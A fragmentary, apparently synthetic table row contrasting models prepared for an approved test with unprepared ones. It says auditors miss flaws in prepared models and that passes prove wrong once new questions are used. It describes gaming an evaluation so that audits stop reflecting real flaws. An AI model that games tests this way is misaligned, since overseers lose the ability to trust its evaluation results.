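| Developers prepare models for the approved test | Auditors catch flaws in unprepared models but miss them in prepared ones | Passes are wrong when the second team uses new questions | They reach similar verdicts until they change the questions |
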